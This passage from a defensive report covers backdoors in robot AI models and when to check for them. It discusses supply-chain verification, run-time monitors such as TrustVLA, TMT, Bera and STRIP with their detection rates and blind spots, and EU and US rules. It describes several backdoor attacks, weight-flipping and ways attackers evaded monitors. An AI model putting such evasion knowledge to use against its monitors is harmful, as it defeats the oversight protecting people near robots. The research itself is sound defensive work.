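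Parts that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters for image generators that produced the attacker's result in 97.9% to 98.7% of tests when loaded together, but in 2.8% to 4.6% when loaded individually. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations. A robot maker doesn't have to test them all, but it should test every combination it ships.

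Security depends on the final version of every part, as Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of agents that respond to sound. Updating a module, editing an instruction file, compressing a model or adding an adapter therefore calls for a new test.

Most of this testing can be done without a physical robot. A program can send a planner thousands of commands and compare the plans with those from the verified base model. Simulation can then show whether suspicious plans reach the controls, which leaves far fewer tests for the physical machine. But even a thorough test can miss the trigger. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, therefore recommends treating a language model's output as an untrusted suggestion and keeping it separate from the software that carries out safety-critical actions.

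## Whether the checks can wait until the robot is running

A robot maker could skip most of the work of checking signatures, demonstrations and adapters, and instead watch the finished robot and step in when a backdoor activates. The case for checking earlier rests on five claims:

- Fine-tuning and compression change a model's files, so they no longer match the publisher's hashes.
- Publishers rarely supply the original training data or a clean model for comparison.
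- The trigger may never appear during testing.
- A robot's control loop leaves little time to examine each action.
- Nobody can undo physical harm.

All five claims are mostly true, but they don't all favour early checks. If anything, the claim about triggers is a better reason to monitor the robot while it is running than to check it beforehand.

### Hashes, data and clean models

A robot maker that doesn't keep the original download has to check its signature before fine-tuning or compressing the model, because those steps change the hash and the company can't connect the converted copy to the publisher. A company that stores the original can check its signature months later, even if its robots run a converted copy. If the check fails then, though, the robots have been running a suspect model for months.

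The robot maker also needs its own hashes. It can sign the finished model at the end of integration, and each robot can verify that signature when it starts. A single check at download would miss the attack described in *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which alters a few stored weights of a deployed model without retraining it. Such changes can occur in memory and leave the file on disk intact, so the robot would have to check the loaded weights too.

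A robot maker can't inspect training demonstrations that the publisher never released, whether it checks before integration or after. The shortage of data is still a reason to ask for it early, because a customer has more bargaining power before it pays a supplier, and a contractor may delete its recordings once the job is finished.

The lack of a clean model mostly affects repairs. Like weight resetting and OrthoPurify, the method in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* needs trusted original weights. It finds the channels that react most strongly to small disturbances and restores their pretrained values. It lowered attack success to nearly zero and, unlike run-time defences, adds no computation once the model is in use. But several run-time defences need only recordings of the robot working normally, not a clean model.

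### Triggers that testing misses

Riaño and colleagues tested their world models on clean data, as an ordinary acceptance test would, and the tests never exposed the triggered behaviour. They also searched the models for hidden triggers with DECREE, which had worked on most of the CLIP backdoors. They could tell tampered models from clean ones when they gave DECREE the attacker's internal target, which a real user wouldn't have. Without the target, tampered models scored from 0.66 to 0.95 and clean ones from 0.28 to 0.95, so no cut-off could separate them reliably.

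These results are a good reason not to rely on early tests alone, but they don't show that later checks are worse. An attacker who wants to use a backdoor must eventually present the trigger, and a monitor running at that moment can examine the trigger itself. The monitor still has to recognise it and respond before the robot does any damage.

### How TrustVLA works

The strongest evidence that a robot maker could leave the checks until the robot is running comes from TrustVLA, a defence that Fu and colleagues released in July 2026. It runs alongside an unmodified VLA. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, but must record a small set of normal episodes where the robot will work.

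TrustVLA first measures how uncertain the model is about each part of the camera image. A VLA divides the image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. At every layer, TrustVLA converts the signal for each patch into a positive score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then adds up these scores to get the total evidence, E. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the uncertainty is

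U = V / (E + 2V)

With almost no evidence, U is close to one half. It falls to 1/3 when E equals V, and to 1/12 when E is ten times V.

In a normal scene, U varies a good deal from patch to patch. When Fu and colleagues showed backdoored models their triggers, U fell and became nearly uniform across the image. TrustVLA combines this sign with two related ones into a single risk score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit set slightly above nearly all the scores from the normal episodes.

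After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the part of the image that caused it. It picks out patches that receive unusually high attention in the network's late layers compared with the network as a whole, and groups them into regions of at most 16 of the image's 256 patches. It hides each region in turn and recalculates the risk score. If hiding a region brings the score back to normal, the region probably contains the trigger. TrustVLA then paints over that region to match the surroundings and gives the repaired image to the VLA. If hiding any one region doesn't bring the score back to normal, TrustVLA reports a fault so that the robot can stop.

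Hiding the regions one by one works better than choosing a region by attention alone, because the model's attention is also high on the objects it is supposed to pick up. In a test on BadVLA with 200 triggered episodes per suite, the robot completed 74.0% of its tasks when the region was chosen by attention alone and 88.4% with the full method.

### What TrustVLA achieved

Without a defence, both BadVLA and INFUSE made every triggered episode fail. The table shows how much of each attack's effect remained with TrustVLA running, measured over 500 triggered episodes per suite.

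| LIBERO suite | BadVLA, attack success | INFUSE, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Object | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Goal | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Ten long tasks | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| Average | 7.0% | 2.2% |

No repair tested on these two attacks, including weight resetting, came close without knowledge of the trigger. The INFUSE result is especially useful because that backdoor had already survived clean fine-tuning.

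TrustVLA missed 11 of 2,000 triggered episodes for BadVLA and none for INFUSE, so most of the remaining failures happened after an alarm. When Fu and colleagues gave the program the trigger's exact location and it painted the trigger out, the BadVLA models completed 96.1% of triggered episodes, compared with 90.2% when TrustVLA located the trigger itself.

There were no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for each attack. This result is excellent but still statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 670, which would mean one or two false alarms a day for a robot that does 1,000 tasks daily. The result also depends on having enough normal recordings. In a smaller test of the risk score, the false alarm rate was 17.2% when calibrating with five clean samples and 2.5% with forty.

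Fu and colleagues then put a backdoored Pi-0.5 in control of a physical arm with six joints and two cameras.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger | With the trigger | With the trigger and TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Place and stack blocks | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

TrustVLA restored most of the successes that the trigger had eliminated, but it could not restore those lost when the backdoor was planted, so the strawberry task stayed far below the clean model's 26. Fu and colleagues did not report trials of the arm with TrustVLA running and no trigger in view, so they give no false-alarm rate for the arm. In simulation, Pi-0.5 was harder to protect than OpenVLA on the long tasks, where BadVLA's attack still succeeded 24.1% of the time.

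Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that occupy a small part of the camera image, which excludes trigger words, unusual starting positions and tints over the whole image. Their defence also needs access to the model's internal signals, so it won't work with a closed online service.

The TrustVLA paper makes no claim about attackers who design a backdoor to evade TrustVLA. It does report tests on two models trained to look normal to TrustVLA, which flagged all 50 triggered episodes for each model and raised no false alarms in 50 clean ones. This is mildly encouraging, but a determined attacker would try many more variations.

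### Tests by another team

*TMT* presents a run-time detector of the same name and compares it with TrustVLA and nine other detectors. The detectors learned normal operation from three of LIBERO's ten long tasks, then had to detect triggers during the other seven. This test is realistic because robots often get new tasks after delivery. The attacks included DropVLA, which makes a robot open its gripper at the wrong moment.

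| Attack | TrustVLA: triggered episodes caught | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: triggered episodes caught | TMT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |

With GoBA, TrustVLA raised the alarm more often when the trigger was absent than when it was present. It is understandable that TrustVLA misses DropVLA's trigger, which is partly a word, but GoBA's trigger is a physical object, the kind TrustVLA is supposed to handle. Even after calibration on all the tasks, TrustVLA caught only 18.6% of GoBA episodes, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain the failure either. On a physical arm, it caught none and gave false alarms in 8.3% of normal runs.

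TMT's researchers had an interest in a poor result for TrustVLA, and another team might tune it better. But they reproduced its perfect detection of BadVLA, which suggests that they ran it properly. TrustVLA more likely did poorly because the two attacks used to develop it disrupt the robot's behaviour, while GoBA makes the robot carry out a different task competently. TrustVLA's low averages are therefore good evidence about BadVLA and INFUSE, but not about visual triggers in general.

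TMT might not catch attacks reliably until the robot has already experienced one, which also qualifies its reported figures. One part of the detector learns what the model's normal inputs look like. Another predicts how the model's internal signals change from one layer to the next, but TMT selects which layer to monitor using a run it has already identified as an attack. Without this second part, TMT caught only 15.2% of the DropVLA episodes in unfamiliar tasks.

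### Reconstructing the camera image

*When Attention Betrays*, a February 2026 paper by some of TrustVLA's developers, describes a similar earlier defence called Bera. Bera compares the features of each image patch with those from successful clean runs and looks for patches that attract unusual attention in the later layers. It masks the patches that look suspicious on both counts, and a separate network fills in the masked areas.

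The team tested the defence with OpenVLA and another VLA, DexGraspVLA, on four tasks that included picking up a drinks can and shaking hands. Without the defence, the trigger produced the attacker's action in 90% to 97% of the 30 trials per task. With it, the trigger did so in 3% to 13%, or one to four trials per task. When the trigger was absent, the defence reduced the number of successful trials by at most one in 30.

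Stopping the attacker's action didn't always let the robot complete its task. With Bera running, DexGraspVLA completed 74.2% of its tasks when the trigger was present and 85.8% when it was absent. The 74.2% was still far higher than the next-best method's 34.2%. Bera was less effective when the trigger was an object that fitted naturally into the scene, the kind a sensible attacker would choose.

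The paper gives no timings. Each demonstration in its dataset pairs one image, taken before the arm moves, with the whole movement that follows. The robot may therefore have needed only one repaired image per grasp. A VLA that takes a new picture every few movements would have to run the defence much more often.

### Filtering suspicious inputs

STRIP, a method developed for image classifiers, tests whether one feature of an image dominates the model's output. The defender blends the incoming image with several clean ones and runs the model on each blend. A normal model's outputs should vary with the blends, but a backdoored model's outputs stay almost the same if the image contains a trigger that survives the blending.

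Riaño and colleagues applied STRIP to their planner by making eight blends of each camera image and comparing the first action planned from each. They scored it by the probability that a triggered image looks more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. STRIP scored 1.00 for one type of trigger but 0.72 for a fainter one that the blending washed out.

A version that needs less computation compares the encoder's latent states without planning any actions. It scored 1.00 for both triggers. Riaño and colleagues then altered the attack to evade this version, and its score fell to 0.49, while the trigger still hijacked 96% of episodes. A perfect score on older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch an attacker who knows the robot uses it.

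STRIP also did poorly on VLAs in *TMT*, where it caught 22.6% of BadVLA episodes and 4.0% of GoBA episodes in unfamiliar tasks. After calibration on all tasks, it caught 80.4% of GoBA episodes with a 3.0% false alarm rate. A monitor that works well at delivery can therefore become nearly useless when the robot gets new tasks, unless someone recalibrates it.

Syeda and Elmahallawy designed backdoors to stay inactive unless several conditions hold. These backdoors lowered Isolation Forest's detection rate from 96–98% to 1–18%. Tests that repeated an input or compared the overall pattern of actions still flagged most of them, but those tests started from inputs known to contain the trigger, so they don't show that a monitor would notice the attack during normal work.

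### Time to react

Only some defences are fast enough to run within a robot's control loop. When no trigger was present, TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each VLA call, which took 103 to 114 milliseconds on its own. OpenVLA's original controller takes a command every 200 milliseconds, so routine monitoring would fit within that interval.

Searching for a trigger takes longer. In triggered episodes, TrustVLA's average time rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds per call, but it ran the search on only 3% to 8% of calls. Dividing the extra time by that share gives roughly 0.4 seconds per search. A robot that waited for the result would miss about two commands. An arm can usually hold still for that long, but a walking robot may not be able to. Fu and colleagues ran their large tests on data-centre processors, and a robot's onboard computer would probably be slower.

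STRIP requires much more computation with a planner. LeWorldModel's planner evaluates 9,000 action sequences for each plan, and checking eight blends as well as the original image raises this to 81,000. Riaño and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time control. The TMT paper excludes STRIP from its comparison on a physical arm because STRIP exceeded the time available.

A fast program may still detect an attack late. TMT raised its alarm for BadVLA at the first model call with the trigger in view. Its average delay after that call was 0.28 calls for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA. OpenVLA-OFT can produce eight movements per call, so under DropVLA the arm might make about 45 movements before the alarm. These averages leave out the triggered episodes that TMT never detected, which were about a quarter of the total for DropVLA.

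### When an alarm comes too late

The best reason not to rely on a monitor alone is that the robot could cause physical harm. Forty-five movements are enough for it to drop a knife or hit someone's hand. A planner with a world model could compare the next state it predicts with what the camera then shows, but as Riaño and colleagues point out, this check works only after the robot has taken the first affected action.

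Even after a quick alarm, the robot needs a safe way to respond, because its controller has to issue some command at every step. Freezing may be safe for an arm above a table, but a walking robot could fall, and an arm holding a heavy object might need to lower it first. The robot maker has to design and test a safe response for each situation before the robot starts work. An attacker could still use the trigger to stop the robot repeatedly, which is much better than an injury but could shut down a production line.

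The danger of irreversible harm is a reason to check early, but early checks may not be enough, because an audit that misses the trigger won't prevent the harm when the trigger appears. Huang and colleagues found that defences applied after training only partly suppressed their backdoor and often made the robot worse at ordinary tasks. They call for protection during training, adaptation and deployment.

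### What has to happen when

Only some of the checks must take place before or during integration. Screening demonstrations can prevent a backdoor only if it happens before the model trains on them. A later search may still find the poisoned episodes, but deleting them from the dataset won't remove the backdoor from the weights. The robot maker must also verify the publisher's signature before that training, unless it keeps the original files. An audit can take place later, and the robot maker has to repeat it after every change to the model anyway.

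| Check | When it must first happen | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Before anyone changes the files, unless the originals are kept | For every new download |
| Screening of demonstrations | Before training on them | For every new batch |
| Robot maker's own signature | At the end of integration | After every update, with a check at each start |
| Audit for triggers | Before the robot starts work | After fine-tuning, compression or a new adapter |
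| Calibration of a run-time monitor | Before the robot starts work | When the model, tasks or surroundings change |

Run-time defences also need preparation before the robot is running. TrustVLA and TMT need recordings of normal work, and Bera also needs a trained network to fill in the image. If those recordings contain the trigger, the monitor may learn to treat it as normal. A robot maker also needs to choose a model with accessible internal signals at the start of integration, because it can't easily add that access to a closed service later.

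A monitor adds protection against backdoors that every earlier check missed, including any that someone introduces after delivery. It could also make the next repair much more effective, because unlearning works best when the defender has the trigger. An alarm from TrustVLA includes an image and the region of it that caused the alarm. A robot maker could save that image, reproduce the trigger in simulation and use it to repair the model on every robot of the same type. None of these teams has tested that combination, but TMT's repair worked well with a known trigger.

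## Official guidance and law on the origin of models and data

A robot maker that skipped all of these checks would break few laws in December 2026. Governments have published detailed advice on securing models and data, but most of the binding rules that could cover a robot's model do not apply yet.

### Advice from eight countries

Security agencies in eight countries issued the current version of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) had published the first version the previous October. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists the other partners as the cyber-security agencies of Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Kingdom, South Korea's National Intelligence Service, and the United States'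 National Security Agency.

The full text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers AI in general and has no advice specific to robots. The agencies list backdoors as a risk, and the table shows which of their main measures would help against them.

| Area | Measure | Use against a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Quarantine outside data and test it before use | Could find poisoned demonstrations before training |
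| Data | Check hashes and signatures | Reveals changes after publication, but not earlier poison |
| Data | Remove or disguise sensitive details | None, because this protects privacy |
| Models | Use file formats that cannot run code | None, because a backdoor can be in the weights |
| Models | Keep a registry of approved versions | Helps staff avoid an untested copy |
| Models | Test performance at the start and periodically | Little, unless the tests include the trigger |
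| Models | Prune, compress or fine-tune before use | Unreliable in the robot experiments |
| Models | Monitor inputs and outputs | Could detect the trigger or its effects during use |
| Software | Verify and scan packages, and keep an inventory | Helps against a bad package, but not bad weights |
| Third parties | Put security duties and audit rights in contracts | Can give the buyer access to data and records |

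None of this is compulsory. The agencies leave each organisation to choose measures according to its own assessment of the risks.

The advice on quarantine is sound because it puts screening before training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists this advice among the additions made in March. But the agencies don't specify a test for poison or how much poison a test should catch, so a robot maker could follow the advice with a filter as unreliable as the one tested on GoBA.

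The advice on "model refining" is weaker. The agencies call pruning, compression and fine-tuning effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious modifications, though they say performance often drops. They explain that changing the weights can disrupt malware hidden there. This makes sense for malware, which may need exact stored values to work, but the INFUSE backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, and pruning ruined several VLAs. A robot maker that relied on this advice could end up with a worse robot and unjustified confidence in it.

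The agencies also suggest training several models on different datasets, or different parts of one, and comparing their behaviour. A robot maker could divide its demonstrations by contributor and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each part. If one contributor had supplied poisoned demonstrations, only the copy trained on them should have the backdoor, although the copies would differ visibly only when the trigger appeared. The comparison would not expose a backdoor in the base checkpoint, because every copy would inherit it.

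The contract terms may be the most useful part for a small company. A buyer with audit rights could obtain a contractor's demonstrations and training settings. The agencies advise organisations to raise security with suppliers early, require them to report incidents and demand an AI bill of materials.

The agencies say earlier joint reporting confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. They name no victim and describe no incident, so their statement doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a robot's data.

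Earlier guidance on AI data security, which American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025, covers poisoning in more detail. For example, an attacker can buy an expired web domain that a dataset still links to and replace the images there, though this matters less for robot datasets that store their own video. The agencies also say that the developer of a foundation model should be able to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material, but a developer who had never checked for poisoning could truthfully certify this.

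### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This explicitly includes, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. A backdoored base checkpoint is a clear example of a poisoned component. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test, so a provider could choose among signatures, data screening and audits.

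These duties have not started. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as certain safety systems in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

The same amendment means that Article 15 will not apply directly to most industrial robots even then. These robots are machinery, and the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to Eurogip, a French workplace safety body, this means the Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides for laws on Section B products to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

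The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add these requirements to the Machinery Regulation. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Without a suitable record, nobody could tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The same problem would arise after an accident with a backdoored robot.

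In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show that a machine complies with the Machinery Regulation, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. Ståhl and Romani correctly object that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee, but a good standard on poisoning could still give robot makers a concrete test to run.

Surgical robots are a partial exception, because the medical device regulations remain in Section A. A surgical robot that uses a model such as GR00T-H could therefore fall directly under Article 15 from August 2028.

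It is also unclear whether a robot's main model counts as high-risk. An AI component of a product qualifies only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the recitals to the Omnibus, whether AI performs a safety function depends on the provider's intended purpose, so AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not. A model that stops an arm when a person approaches clearly does, but a VLA that moves boxes might not, even though a backdoor could make the robot hit someone. If the Commission uses the same definition for machinery, that definition could exclude the model that most needs checking.

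Two other EU laws will apply to robots sooner. One, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine will have to record evidence of changes to that software. These rules could help against someone who replaces a model after delivery, but they would do little about a backdoor already in the checkpoint when the manufacturer installed it.

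The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main duties begin, they must also choose third-party components carefully, including open-source ones, and keep an inventory of software components. Products with known exploitable vulnerabilities can't be sold from that date. This would probably rule out a commercial robot with LeRobot's unfixed pickle flaw, but the ban doesn't cover undiscovered backdoors.

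The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of weights belongs in the inventory. A robot maker should include the base checkpoint anyway, since it can affect the robot's behaviour as much as any program.

| EU rule | What it means for a robot's model | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report vulnerabilities under active attack | 11 September 2026 |
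| Machinery Regulation | Protect safety software and record changes | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Take measures against data and model poisoning | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Check components and protect software | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, products still in Section A | Take measures against data and model poisoning | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | The Commission has yet to write them | Deadline for writing them: August 2028 |

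Some manufacturers may also meet Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that satisfies the Act's cybersecurity requirements counts as satisfying those in Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a declaration that covers only ordinary software flaws should not be enough for poisoned data.

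### American rules about who made the machine

The United States appears to have no equivalent of Article 15 for robots. Its closest federal rules restrict machines and software by origin. In December 2025, the government restricted new foreign-made drone models and components. A Commerce Department rule bars automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027 cars. Neither rule sets a test for hidden behaviour in an AI model.

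In September 2026, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill in Congress to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Because it was still only a bill, it put no duty on robot makers.

Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want stronger restrictions. They published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they investigated where the models come from, how developers train them and how companies acquire them. Their three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, so the investigation did not focus on robots.

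In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that a model is even harder to remove, because people can download, adapt and rename it, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

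Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the proposed federal ban would allow narrow waivers. The recommendations have no legal force.

### Country of origin and the integrity of a file

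The limits of signatures and audits are a good argument for excluding some suppliers. If a government could pressure a publisher into planting a backdoor, a robot maker might reasonably refuse that publisher's models even if they passed every test. The chairmen similarly warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

Part of their evidence is that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This resembles a backdoor because a particular signal changes the model's behaviour. But it doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour deliberately, since training a model to avoid certain subjects might cause it as a side effect.

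The main objection to such exclusions is that a model's country of origin doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with a particular file. A rule based only on the original developer's country would exclude an untouched Chinese checkpoint whose digest matches the publisher's, but allow a stranger's altered copy of OpenVLA, which was developed mainly in the United States. Researchers have planted backdoors in OpenVLA.

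A country label can also be hard to apply. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco's finding that such labels can hide the older models on which a new one depends. Cisco sells security products and benefits from concern about this problem, but the difficulty also arises in robotics. NVIDIA built Cosmos-Reason1, a model for reasoning about the physical world, by further training a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A rule based on country would have to specify whether the resulting model is American or Chinese.

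A ban on Chinese models would not stop a contributor, in China or elsewhere, from poisoning a shared training dataset. OpenVLA, for example, was trained on demonstrations from laboratories in several countries.

The objection is therefore right about individual files, but origin still matters when the buyer doesn't trust the publisher. A robot maker has to decide whose models to accept and then verify that it has the right file. The chairmen also recommend a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. If these records included digests of the weights and datasets, they would help with both tasks and be more useful than a country label alone.

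### What companies do now

In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, five of the 18 respondents (28%) reported that their organisation had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems. The 18 respondents came from only 13 organisations, so the result may count some organisations more than once. The list of participants also included GCSCC, the Oxford centre that helped run the survey.

The accompanying workshop took place in September 2025, a month before the first version of the Australian guidance, so its findings can't show whether the guidance has had any effect. Participants described companies expanding their use of AI without suitable controls and staff bypassing security policies to work faster. Many systems used open-source models and data that nobody had vetted or traced. Plexal and GCSCC also warn that someone can poison a model during fine-tuning, after it has passed its safety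 checks.

The companies in the House investigation show how hard it can be to keep track of models. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere had built its main coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, but this became public only after an outside developer identified it, whereas customers with a bill of materials would have known from the start.

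DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most other uses to a new model almost immediately. A robot maker might need longer because it would have to fine-tune and compress the replacement, then repeat its tests on the physical robot.
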